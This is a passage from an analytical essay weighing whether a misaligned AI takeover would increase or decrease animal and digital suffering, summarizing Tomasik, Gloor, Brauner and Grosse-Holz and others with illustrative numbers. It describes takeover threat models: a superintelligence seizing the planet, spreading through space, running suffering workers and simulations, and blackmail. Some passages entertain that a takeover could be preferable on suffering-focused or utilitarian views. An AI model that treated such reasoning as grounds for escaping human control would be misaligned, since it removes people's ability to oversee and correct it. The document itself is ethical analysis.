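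From a suffering-focused view, humans could increase animal suffering far more than they could reduce it. Eckerström Liedholm points out that the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, but people could stock a vast number of other planets with animals or run a vast number of simulations of them. People who give priority to suffering have good reason to fear an increase in wildlife, even if they have no idea whether happiness or suffering predominates in nature. With the same uncertainty, people who weigh the two equally would have no reason to expect the increase to be good or bad.

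Jo_ thought that both a rogue AGI and a human-friendly one would be good for animals in most scenarios but bad on average, because in a few scenarios they would spread animals to other planets. He put the chance of this at 0.1 per cent or less for a rogue AGI, and at least ten times higher for a human-friendly one.

Suppose that terraforming would create 10,000 times as much animal suffering as Earth contains now, and that either kind of AGI would end all of Earth's animal suffering if it didn't terraform. The 10,000 is invented, and the assumption that all of Earth's animal suffering would end is optimistic. If Earth's present animal suffering counts as 1, a rogue AGI with a 0.1 per cent chance of terraforming brings an almost certain gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, for a total of about −9. A human-friendly AGI with a 1 per cent chance of terraforming comes to about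 −99. Animals do well in at least 99 per cent of cases either way, so the negative totals come entirely from the remaining cases. If terraforming created only 50 times as much suffering as Earth contains, both totals would be positive.

Tremlett countered that terraforming would need extremely capable AI, and that more capable AI is harder to align. Most worlds in which an AI could terraform planets might therefore be ones in which it had escaped human control. Jo_ replied that people might terraform planets with less advanced technology, and that the most capable systems may not be much harder to align than AGI in general. Tremlett's argument also leaves out motive, which Jo_'s depends on. People have reasons to want forests and animals around them that an AI with unrelated goals would probably lack.

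Jo_ was tentative about his position. He expected digital minds to outnumber animals in the future, and didn't think his estimate was a reason to oppose work on AI safety.

### Which civilizations expand

Some suffering-focused writers, including Buhler, think there is a general reason to expect that whoever settles space will care little about suffering. Groups that care accept limits on their growth. They might refuse to stock a planet with animals, or test whether a new kind of digital worker can feel before making billions of copies. Groups that don't care grow faster without these limits and eventually control most territory and resources, even if few people shared their outlook at the start.

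Small differences in growth rates can lead to large differences in size. If two groups start out equal and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent, the first will be about 138 times as large as the second after 500 years.

The argument assumes that groups compete to settle space. A single world government could expand at its own pace and be careful, and a treaty that all competitors kept would protect the careful ones. The argument also assumes that concern for suffering always slows expansion. A group that wanted to prevent suffering throughout the galaxy would have a strong reason to expand, if only to arrive before the others, and could put off acting on the scruples that would slow it down most. It might then forget its original purpose, or never find a safe time to stop competing.

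AIs would face the same competitive pressure as humans. Lizka and Ben West suggest that AI systems that show consideration for animals may lose out to others if doing so puts them at any disadvantage. If several competing AIs took over, the winners would therefore probably be the ones that devoted the fewest resources to avoiding suffering.

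## Why might an AI takeover create suffering instead of ending it?

An AI with no concern for suffering might kill every animal on Earth and then build things that can suffer. Many suffering-focused writers fear that it would build them in numbers far beyond anything on Earth. They therefore find little comfort in a takeover, however bad they think life is on farms and in the wild. The earlier totals for life on Earth left out whatever the AI built afterwards, so a takeover that left the planet dead raised the score from −7.31 to zero.

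### How AI differs from a pandemic or a nuclear war

If people died out and nothing replaced them, nobody from Earth would settle space and spread suffering there. For someone who cares only about suffering, the main loss would be the chance to help beings on other worlds. Gloor thinks this chance is small because the universe looks empty.

He regards a misaligned superintelligence as a different kind of catastrophe from a pandemic or nuclear war, which would set technology back, perhaps permanently. A superintelligence would develop technology as far as possible and would probably settle space in pursuit of whatever goals it had.

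Most pandemics and wars would not kill everyone, however. Gloor estimates a roughly 80 to 93 per cent chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. The survivors would multiply, and although they might lack the fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution, they would have plenty of time to rebuild. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few thousand years would make almost no difference to how many beings eventually live. Civilization might collapse again, but he doubts that it would keep collapsing forever.

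On these figures, between 7 and 20 out of 100 such catastrophes would permanently keep Earth's descendants out of space. In the rest, a rebuilt civilization would eventually reach space, and Gloor thinks it would more likely than not carry a greater risk of vast suffering than the present one. He is not confident about this, and he says he hadn't studied recovery in much detail and was relying partly on conversations with people who had.

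### Why almost any goal leads to space

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor listed several ways a misaligned AI might cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017) described them in more detail in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. All of them would cause much more suffering if the AI spread beyond Earth.

The usual reason for expecting an AI to spread beyond Earth after a takeover is that energy, materials and computing power help with almost any goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a superintelligent spam filter. Its safest strategy is to take control of the planet and kill everyone who might send spam. It then keeps gathering resources because it can never be completely sure it has succeeded. If it is 99.99 per cent certain, it might use a whole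 galaxy's computing power to reach 99.991 per cent. It would also have to leave Earth eventually to survive the Sun's expansion, in about seven billion years.

This would happen only if the AI is a maximizer, which always prefers a slightly better result, however much it uses up of materials it doesn't otherwise value. Most people aren't like this about most things. They look for a good enough job or dinner and then stop. Developers might also manage to build systems that limit their own impact, and leaving the solar system might turn out to take a great deal of resources.

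Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, calls the paperclip maximizer "almost certainly too simplistic", since an uncontrolled AI may not be a single agent with one precise goal, but he does not conclude that the outcome would be peaceful. Gloor suspects that a future shared by several AIs would be especially likely to contain sentient systems, because each AI would have to constantly predict and react to its rivals under time pressure, and abilities like these may be connected with sentience.

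An AI gathering resources would harm Earth's animals by destroying their habitats, but that harm would end when the animals died out. The greater danger is that an AI could create far more sufferers in space. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, whereas the high estimate for sentient animals on Earth is 10<sup>18</sup>. If an AI used one star to create just a millionth of the minds it could support, and they all suffered, there would be 10<sup>19</sup> sufferers, ten times the high estimate for animals on Earth. An AI that makes paperclips would not value minds for their own sake, so it would create even that many only if it had some other reason.

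### Workers that feel pain

An AI that took over might create workers that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor argue, by analogy with animals, that an AI could have a use for "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger computer system that might themselves be able to suffer. Pain guides animals' behaviour, and evolution produced it, or something like it, in a wide variety of species, so it may be the simplest way of making a creature avoid damage. An AI building robots, or programs that plan and make decisions, might give them pain for the same reason.

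An AI whose workers could suffer might not give them much pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative and positive emotions serve different purposes. Fear makes an animal run away, and disgust makes it get rid of something. Joy has no such specific purpose, but it encourages play and exploration, which build strength, skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed, and preferred them not to gain resources of their own, might therefore make them able to feel fear but not joy.

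Tomasik considers moderately intelligent robots building factories for an AI in places too unpredictable for a fixed program. If they find their way and avoid danger much as animals do, he thinks they might well feel something like stress or fear when things go wrong. A sensible design would let a robot switch off its fear before sacrificing itself, as soldier ants and bees sacrifice themselves for their colonies. But a robot that cared only about the AI's project might still find failure extremely distressing.

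An AI's use of machine workers would cause great suffering only if machines can suffer, the most efficient worker for the job is one that suffers, and the AI needs such workers in large numbers. The second condition is doubtful. A car can warn its driver that the engine is overheating without feeling hot, and designers far cleverer than people might build workers that do everything without feeling. Sotala and Gloor mention David Pearce's idea of minds that are always happy but motivated by "gradients of bliss", the pull towards greater happiness. But an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to prefer such minds if they worked even slightly less well than minds that suffer.

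Much also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, few of an AI's components may be able to suffer. If very simple processes can suffer, an AI might unintentionally create vast numbers of sufferers, more like insects in a hive than like people. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this with factory farming, which multiplied the number of farmed animals because people found them useful.

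### Experiments on animals and minds

An AI might also want to learn about minds. Tomasik suggests that it could keep some of Earth's animals for laboratory experiments before destroying the rest. A few captive mice and monkeys would probably suffer in much the same way as laboratory animals do now, but there would be far fewer of them than there are animals on farms today.

Digital subjects could be much more numerous than biological ones. Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. It might, for example, simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them into different situations to study their psychology, and delete them afterwards. It could do the same with simulated dogs or octopuses. Tomasik worries that an AI exploring the range of possible minds would not use any digital equivalent of anaesthesia.

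A superintelligence could presumably work out a great deal without experiments, so the harm depends on there being no painless way to learn the rest. Tomasik cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains are like that, a model that feels nothing might be too simple to be useful.

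But an AI may not need exact predictions. People can predict that a dog will run from a fire without simulating its brain. An AI also needs to discover a fact about dogs only once, whereas people who eat chicken need more chickens every week. So experiments would probably cause less suffering than a permanent workforce, unless the AI had endless questions or needed an enormous number of trials to answer them.

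### Simulated evolution

An AI spreading through space would have reason to learn how often intelligent life appears elsewhere, what such aliens want, and whether they build AIs of their own. To find out, it might run an enormous number of simulations of life evolving on planets with different starting conditions.

If an AI simulated Earth's history closely enough for the simulated animals to feel, the simulation would contain hundreds of millions of years of hunger, parasites and predation. Each such simulation would add about as much suffering as has ever occurred on Earth. Anyone who had welcomed a takeover because it ended wild-animal suffering would then have to accept that it had restarted that suffering, many times over if the AI ran many simulations.

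Tomasik doubts that an AI could simulate whole planets exactly. As far as anyone knows, simulating a physical process down to its smallest parts takes more matter and energy than the process itself, so an AI with billions of planets could exactly simulate at most billions of planets at a time. It would more likely use rough models and save the detail for important things, such as the cells of any organisms that appeared.

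How much suffering this would involve depends on how detailed the simulations would need to be. Ecologists already simulate populations of foxes and rabbits using a few numbers, and no one thinks those simulations feel anything. To learn how often intelligence evolves on a planet, an AI would probably need more detail than that, but perhaps not a working nervous system for each rabbit. If the simulations took less computation, the AI could run more of them, but the animals in them would be less likely to feel anything.

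As with wildlife on other planets, people who give priority to suffering have more reason to object to such simulations than people who weigh happiness and suffering equally.

### Conflict and threats

The suffering discussed so far is a by-product, but an AI could also cause suffering on purpose to influence someone who cares about it. Althaus and Gloor point out that a power without compassion could threaten to create suffering unless a compassionate rival gives it what it wants. It might choose the victims its rival cares about most, so a rival especially concerned for animals might face a threat to create tormented animals.

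An AI takeover could create suffering if one power threatened to cause it in order to blackmail another. This requires at least two powers, one of which cares about suffering. An indifferent AI, such as a paperclip maximizer, could not be blackmailed this way. The power that cares might be an AI that developers had successfully aligned, or an alien civilization that the takeover AI met much later. The threat must also fail, since a threat that works need not be carried out. Others would have little reason to threaten an agent known never to give in, but a rival might wrongly expect it to give in, or carry out a threat to convince the next victim.

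Ordinary war could also cause suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two space-faring civilizations fighting along an immense frontier, at least one of which contains large numbers of sentient minds. The animals or digital creatures living in the disputed space would suffer even if neither side wanted to hurt them.

### Many routes, shared premises

None of these stories is likely to come true exactly as told, but Althaus and Gloor argue that the chance of at least one of several possibilities coming true can be high even when each is unlikely. An AI indifferent to suffering needs only one use for suffering minds to have a reason to create them. If there were five independent routes to vast suffering, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent.

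The routes are not independent, however, because simulated workers, experimental subjects and rabbits can suffer only if computers can produce suffering. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, and the 41 per cent applies only if it is true, the combined chance is about 2 per cent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 5 per cent unless some of them used living creatures.

Althaus and Gloor also see weak support in history for the idea that an AI takeover could create suffering. Natural selection operates without regard to anyone's welfare, and it filled the world with suffering animals. Unlike natural selection, which could only modify existing creatures, an AI could plan ahead and discard a design that used pain if it found one that needed fewer resources.

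Althaus and Gloor admit that the same processes could also produce happy minds, but they argue that there are probably fewer ways to arrange matter into something people would value highly than into something terrible, so accidents are more likely to produce terrible things. This is persuasive if a good life needs friendship, freedom and meaning, since these would all have to arise together, but less so if pleasure is enough. A robot that enjoyed its work would then have a good life, and nobody has shown that enjoyment is harder to produce by accident than pain.

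### Factories that feel nothing

The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligence might do best to eliminate consciousness. She argues that consciousness in people accompanies new tasks that need slow, careful attention. An experienced driver on a familiar road hardly has to think about driving. A system that was already an expert in everything might likewise have little need to be conscious.

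Tomasik quotes her and partly agrees. Setting up paperclip factories on unfamiliar planets would take general, adaptable intelligence, but once the factories were running, simple machines could repeat the same steps indefinitely. There would be no predators, parasites or hunger, and few accidents. The AI might not even need ordinary factories if it could assemble its products atom by atom.

He still expects some exceptions. A few intelligent robots would have to watch for changing conditions, and the AI would probably devote several planets' worth of computing power to science and to preparing for aliens. Their total number could still be large. If an AI settled 100 billion planets and kept 1,000 sentient supervisors on each, there would be 100 trillion of them, ten times the lower estimate for wild vertebrates now alive on Earth. How much they suffered would depend on how often things went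 wrong, and a mature factory might go for centuries without trouble.

The reply is weakest when the AI's goal requires constant, varied computation. A paperclip needs no more computation once it is made, but a system that valued solving new problems would never finish. Tomasik adds that people want novelty and company, so a human-controlled future might hold far more sentience than one full of paperclips. He illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers. If Schneider is right about mature technology, a takeover could end in a nearly empty future, and someone who cared only about suffering would have reason to prefer that to the world as it is.

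### Whether computers can suffer

Most of the mechanisms would also create no suffering if digital systems can't feel anything, which the Center on Long-Term Risk considers unlikely. Functionalists hold that a mind is defined by what its parts do, so the right processes would produce a mind in silicon as well as in nerve cells. Even some philosophers who think consciousness is something more than such processes, such as David Chalmers, accept that a computer could be conscious under some circumstances.

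The Center also offers a thought experiment in which engineers copy all the workings of a person's brain into a computer and connect it to a robot with a lifelike face. The robot behaves just as the person would and insists that it is conscious. It would be hard to be certain that this was a pretence.

The example is most persuasive for exact copies of brains. An AI's worker robots might have very little in common with a brain beyond the ability to avoid obstacles, so a person could accept that the copy is conscious but deny that the workers are.

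Recent brain research has not settled whether machines could be conscious. In 2025, a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness, using predictions that rival theorists had agreed on beforehand. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and the results conflicted with some predictions of each theory. The two theories have very different implications for machines. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, and a computer program might do something similar. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters say that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run.

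Gloor also argues that an AI takeover could create suffering even if digital machines can't feel. If consciousness is useful and only some materials can produce it, a superintelligence might use those materials, for instance by growing living tissue or breeding animals to do its work. But it would have reason to do so only if consciousness provided a benefit that unconscious machines couldn't.

### Whether a small chance is enough

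Some sceptics accept that all this is possible but doubt that it is at all likely. In an online discussion, one guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction. Another participant had argued that s-risks could be more than a million times as bad as extinction, in which case their lower probability would hardly matter.

The sceptic objected that "a million times as bad" often results from faulty averaging. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two moral views that use the same units. On one view only suffering counts, so extinction scores −1 and a universe of misery −2,000,000. On the other, extinction is also bad because it prevents a vast happy future, so it scores −2,000,000 and the universe of misery −4,000,000. Misery is 2 million times as bad as extinction on the first view and twice as bad on the second, and averaging these ratios gives about a million. But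 if she averages the scores first, extinction gets about −1,000,000 and misery −3,000,000, which makes misery only three times as bad. If misery is also 100 times less likely than extinction, extinction should worry her more. This objection doesn't apply to a strong negative utilitarian, who isn't divided between the two views and doesn't regard extinction as a loss.

Gloor makes a similar appeal to scale about digital sentience. He argues that the stakes are so high that even a credence of 5 per cent or less would add a great deal to expected suffering. He also thinks a credence that low is hard to justify, because most philosophers of mind consider digital sentience possible.

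Suppose, in addition to the 5 per cent, a 50 per cent chance that a takeover AI spreads into space and a 10 per cent chance that it then uses feeling minds on a large scale. These two figures are invented. The chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.25 per cent. Assuming a takeover is certain to end Earth's present suffering, the expected harm outweighs that gain if the AI's creatures would together suffer more than 400 times as much as Earth's animals do now. If each sufferer were as badly off as an average animal, and there were one for every million minds a star could support, 40 stars would be enough.

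One problem with this method is that its verdict hardly depends on the 5 per cent. If the chance that computers can suffer were one in a million, the AI's creatures would have to suffer 20 million times as much as Earth's animals. That would take 2 million stars, and a single large galaxy has many billions. Almost any chance above zero is therefore enough to condemn a takeover, and a critic could use equally remote chances to defend one. For example, there might be a tiny probability that a paperclip maximizer would stop a cruel alien civilization from filling the same space with misery.

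The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that its concern is not a bet on a bizarre possibility, because superintelligence and space travel are both compatible with known physics. That defends two steps of the argument but doesn't show that an AI would have any use for suffering. Gloor's argument is reasonable if its probabilities rest on evidence or considered philosophical views, as a 5 per cent credence in digital sentience does. If the scale of the possible suffering can make up for having no such grounds, the argument would also support absurd conclusions.

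A 5 per cent chance of astronomical digital suffering counts against a takeover only for people who give some priority to suffering, since someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would care just as much about a 5 per cent chance of astronomical numbers of happy minds. People who settled space might also use digital workers, run simulated worlds and fight wars, so the possibility of digital suffering is a reason to fear both futures. It is a reason to prefer human control only for someone who expects people to create less of this suffering than a misaligned AI would.

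## Which future would contain more suffering?

Hardly anyone has tried to put numbers on whether people would create less of this suffering than a misaligned AI. Tomasik has, though he calls his numbers made up. He scores each source of suffering for a typical rogue AI, which has escaped human control, and for a "human-inspired" AI, whose goals come from human values. The units are arbitrary, with suffering negative and prevented suffering positive.

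### Tomasik's two lists

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines in workers, virtual scientists and so on | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and other research on minds | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
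| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik lists the items without adding them up, so the totals are simple sums of his entries. The human-inspired future comes out slightly worse.

Tomasik expects human empathy to reduce some kinds of suffering. He thinks people would run fewer painful experiments, just as some scientists now try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals, and might design workers that suffer less. But he still rates human-inspired subroutines as worse than those of a paperclip-making AI, because human values are more varied than paperclip production and satisfying them takes constant computation.

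The "strange projects" are ones people would think crazy. For example, a rogue AI might spend everything it had on physics research in case it found a way to get astronomically more of what it wanted. Most such projects would do little harm, but a few might involve enormous numbers of painful simulations.

The entries for a bigger universe cover the remote chance that new physics would let an AI create more space, time or computation, and more suffering along with it. Tomasik thinks people would probably want to expand the universe too, although some would object to, for example, re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos.

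The largest difference between the lists comes from simulations that people would want for their own sake. Players might enjoy a violent video game whose monsters were conscious. In a simulated party, spiders on the ceiling might eat insects that could feel, without the guests noticing or caring. Tomasik doesn't think most simulations would contain intense suffering. He gives them −100 because people might run vast numbers of them, whereas an AI with random goals would have less interest in conscious companions. He also thinks people are more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be.

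### How easily the order changes

The totals differ by 18.2 units, less than a tenth of either. Changing the entry for simulations that people value from −100 to −81 would make the rogue AI future the worse of the two. That is a change of less than a fifth, and nobody could claim to know the entry that precisely.

The rogue AI's total is just as unstable. A paperclip maximizer would want a bigger universe to hold more paperclips, but an AI whose goal was to eliminate cancer would want a smaller one. For such a "minimizer", Tomasik changes the −100 to about +50, which brings the rogue total to −60. He guesses that minimizers are rarer than maximizers. If one rogue AI in ten were a minimizer, the average would be −195.

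Nearly half of the rogue AI's total comes from unforeseen possibilities, which nobody can estimate. Without them, the rogue AI scores −110 and the human-inspired AI −208.2, so the human future looks almost twice as bad. The totals are close only because Tomasik guessed that people would handle surprises better than a rogue AI would. He says that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he hasn't mentioned might outweigh everything on the lists.

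Of two equally bad futures, the much more likely one may deserve more attention. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* imagines a 5 per cent chance of doom and a 90 per cent chance that things go fairly well for people but badly for animals. Someone who cared about animals would put doom first only if she thought it more than 18 times worse (90 ÷ 5), or if it was easier to prevent or more neglected. The ratio between Tomasik's totals is far below 18, so on these odds she would do better to work on how people treat other beings.

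### Why wild animals hardly count

Preserved wildlife and simulated nature together score −3.2, just over 1 per cent of all the suffering in the human column. Farmed animals have no entry, which is surprising given the argument about chickens and cod.

A civilization that captured most of a star's energy could run far more digital minds than the number of animals that forests could feed. Tomasik (2011) points out in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's output. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and plants turn only a little of that into food for animals. Terraforming would also take at least thousands of years, by the estimates Tomasik uses, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred. Digital minds would probably exist before terraformed forests did and wouldn't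 depend on them.

The entries are small only compared with the rest, since wildlife on many planets could still suffer far more than all the animals alive today.

The proportions also depend on whether digital minds can feel. If they can't, and unforeseen possibilities are set aside, the rogue AI scores zero and the human-inspired AI scores −0.2, all of it from wild animals. Someone who is certain that only living creatures can suffer therefore has good reason to keep arguing about farmed and wild animals. But a little doubt changes this, because at a 5 per cent chance of digital sentience, the digital entries in the human column still come to −10.4 (5 per cent of −208), about fifty times the entry for preserved wildlife.

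### The 70 per cent estimate

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that if humans or their successors colonize space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. In this estimate he doesn't weigh happiness against suffering, and he leaves out bargains that people worried about suffering might strike with everyone else.

He argues that for most ways settlers could reduce suffering, there is another way they could increase it at least as much. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and most alien life may be no more sentient than bacteria. Environmentalists might want to leave it alone, and few others would pay for the missions. Spreading life from Earth would be easier, since small capsules of microbes are simpler to send than rescue probes. More planets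 could probably support life than already have it, and life on Earth has already produced sentient animals.

Tomasik would expect total suffering to rise even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and the settlers were determined to help them. The settlers would run orders of magnitude more computation than takes place in those animals, so total suffering would fall only if almost none of that computation involved suffering. People who doubt digital sentience can reject this argument, but they would still have to explain who would pay for the rescue missions.

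The 70 per cent is a probability that suffering will rise and doesn't measure by how much. If settling space had a 70 per cent chance of adding 10 units of suffering and a 30 per cent chance of preventing 30, it would probably add suffering, but on average it would prevent 2 units (9 − 7).

Comparing averages may also be a mistake. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should be sensitive to risk and may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. A cautious person who treated the 70 per cent chance of harm as 80 per cent would value the same gamble at 6 − 8 = −2 and turn it down. The paper concludes that rules like this sometimes favour hastening human extinction, even for people who think happiness matters as much as suffering. Two people who agree on the probabilities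 and values could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they treat risk differently.

### If aliens would settle space instead

Tomasik's estimate assumes that space stays empty if nobody from Earth settles it. Aliens might settle it later, and they might be crueller. He thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization, though he admits that everyone tends to approve of the morals they grew up with.

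To see how much this matters, he supposes that space would contain 0.5 units of suffering if colonized according to human values and 1 unit if colonized by aliens. Let P be the probability that aliens come if people don't. Expected suffering without human colonization is then P units, so human colonization is better when P is above 50 per cent.

But colonists from Earth might not act on human values. Competition could wear those values away, or a rogue AI could take over. Let Q be the probability that this happens, and suppose that the result is as bad as alien colonization. With Q at 50 per cent, which Tomasik thinks may be too low, colonization from Earth has an expected value of

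0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75,

so it beats leaving space to aliens only if P is above 75 per cent.

A rogue AI might also be better or worse than aliens, so Tomasik gives it a value of its own, H. He assumes that aliens are as likely as people to lose control to one. Colonization from Earth is then better if

0.5H − 0.25 > P(0.5H − 0.5).

Doubling both sides gives H − 0.5 > P(H − 1). Since H − 1 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

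P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

| Value of a future run by a rogue AI (H) | How likely aliens must be |
|---|---|
| 0 (no suffering) | more than 50% |
| −1 (as bad as aliens) | more than 75% |
| −2 (twice as bad) | more than 83% |

The worse rogue AIs are, the more likely aliens have to be. Aliens would lose control of their AIs as often as humans would, and the damage those AIs did would far outweigh the difference between human and alien compassion. If rogue AIs compare with human values as they do in Tomasik's two lists, H is about −0.46 and the probability of aliens has to be above 66 per cent.

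Tomasik thinks it's hard to be more than 75 per cent confident that colonizing aliens exist, since nobody has seen a sign of any. Aliens who arrived billions of years later would also find less of the universe within reach, so they could do less harm. And he isn't sure that human compassion is an advantage, because people would tend to create minds like their own, which are the most likely to feel what people call suffering.

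The aliens matter when comparing human survival with extinction by a virus, but they don't affect the comparison between human control and an AI takeover, because an AI that spread through space would keep aliens out just as people would. That comparison depends only on whether H is better or worse than −0.5, and Tomasik's own figures are inconsistent on this. In the simple version above, he sets a rogue AI at −1, twice as bad as human values, but on his two lists it does slightly less harm than human values.

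### The argument that the future will be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, where they count happiness as well as suffering. They begin with a model in which humanity spreads through space much as it is now, taking its animals along. Total welfare is positive when they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they weight by the square root of that number.

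Weighting animals by the square root of their neuron count, rather than by the count itself, makes small animals matter much more. By neuron count, one person counts as much as about 320,000 insects with 250,000 neurons each. By the square root, one person counts as much as only about 566 of them, so each insect's weight relative to a person is 566 times higher. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing any of several other shaky assumptions could also reverse the result, and they conclude that the model doesn't settle the question.

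Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future decision-makers will want, whether these are people, their digital descendants or AIs. They could want roughly what we would want after careful thought, things we are indifferent to, or things we find terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the last of these very unlikely, because agents with different values, such as a paperclip maximizer, would usually be indifferent to human happiness rather than opposed to it. They conclude that welfare created deliberately will mostly be good, and that bad lives will mostly be a side effect of something else.

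They also expect minds designed for happiness to hold far more welfare per unit of resources than workers' minds hold by accident. Suppose 1 of every 100 units of resources goes to minds built for happiness and yields +1,000, while the other 99 go to workers who suffer slightly, at −5 per unit. The total is 1,000 − 495 = +505, even though almost nobody in charge cared about anyone's welfare.

A strong negative utilitarian would score the same future at −495. One critic of the essay, who gives priority to suffering, defends that kind of judgment with a problem philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Take a world of 100 billion blissful people, each with a welfare of +100, for a total of 10 trillion. Then take a world with a trillion people in agony, at −100 each, and 12 quadrillion whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.01 each. Its total is −100 trillion plus 120 trillion, or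 +20 trillion. A total utilitarian must prefer the second world. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt that a large enough sum of small pleasures can make up for agony. (Mild versions of suffering-focused ethics have the same problem. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, multiplying the barely happy population by a hundred produces the same conclusion.)

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that, for people strongly focused on suffering, space settlement looks bad if the universe is otherwise empty. But it may not be empty, and future people might relieve suffering that already exists. They offer a rough estimate, calling its inputs wild guesses:

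1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things that we would care about if we understood more.
2. In that case, future people would spend 25 per cent of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad there.
3. They would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones.

The resources that create new suffering are then 1/40 of the total, or 2.5 per cent. The resources that relieve existing suffering are 0.2 × 0.25 × 39/40, or about 5 per cent. On these figures, humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, since there might not be enough existing suffering to use up the resources for relieving it.

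The critic accepts everything except the ratio of 40 to 1, and would put it at 10 to 1 at most. Civilizations that spread tend to be ones that favour more life, and people who believe they are helping others by creating more of them may create a great deal of suffering. At 10 to 1, new suffering takes 10 per cent of the resources and relief only 4.5 per cent, so humanity makes things worse. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 10 to 1 from 40 to 1.

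A larger gap in the estimate is that it leaves out all new suffering except what people inflict on purpose. In Tomasik's human column, sadists account for 15 of the 278.2 units of suffering, and nearly all the rest comes from people who mean no harm. Unintended suffering on that scale would far outweigh the 5 per cent.

### People compared with a misaligned AI

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on nearly all moral views, space settled by people would be better than space settled by an AI with arbitrary values. They expect even someone strongly focused on suffering to favour preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would colonize space too.

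They support this with algebra that assumes non-human colonizers would create less welfare of any kind, good or bad, because their interests are so different from ours, and that the welfare they did create would have a worse ratio of good to bad. For example, a pessimist might expect 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering in a human future. If an AI's future contained half as much happiness and suffering combined, and half the ratio of happiness to suffering, it would have 12.5 units of happiness and 37.5 of suffering. A pessimist who weighs the two equally would score the human future at −20 and the AI's at −25, and so would prefer human control.

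But someone who counts only suffering compares the human future's 60 with the AI's 37.5 and prefers the AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted that their derivation assumes optimists and pessimists would rank the possible futures in the same order, which they might not. With these numbers, the AI's future contains less suffering as long as its total welfare, good and bad together, is less than 80 per cent of the human future's. A strong negative utilitarian therefore needs to ask mainly how many sentient minds each future would hold, and only then how kindly they would be treated. The critic concludes, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than people would. That agrees with Tomasik's totals but isn't independent support, because it partly rests on his work.

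People in charge could at least change their minds. If our descendants found that settling space did more harm than good, they could stop, whereas extinction is final. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value and consider it small. Only wise and unselfish people would stop for moral reasons, and a future in their hands would go fairly well anyway. The worst futures belong to rulers who don't care. They illustrate this with four equally likely cases:

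| | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing suffering turns out to be what matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness turns out to matter as well | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. If good rulers can call off the settlement of space, their −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, but the −100 does not change. Tomasik is even more sceptical, and expects that most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

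The critic adds that people may find it even harder to sympathize with artificial minds than with chickens, which ended up in factory farms despite a century of moral progress.

### Whether alignment matters to total utilitarians

In 2024 one effective altruist argued that work on aligning AI may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. Utilitarians care that beings are happy or get what they want, whether or not those wants are human. If an unaligned AI and its copies were conscious and achieved their goals, their satisfaction would count as much as anyone's. This argument challenges the usual assumption, among people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe by their own standards.

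Alignment could still matter to a utilitarian if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious. The argument's author doubts they would be. Developers will probably train aligned and unaligned systems on much the same human writing, so even a system that escaped control would have absorbed human ideas about what is valuable and would not be much like a paperclip maximizer. Consciousness also seems to have evolved more than once, since octopuses and people probably both have it and their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

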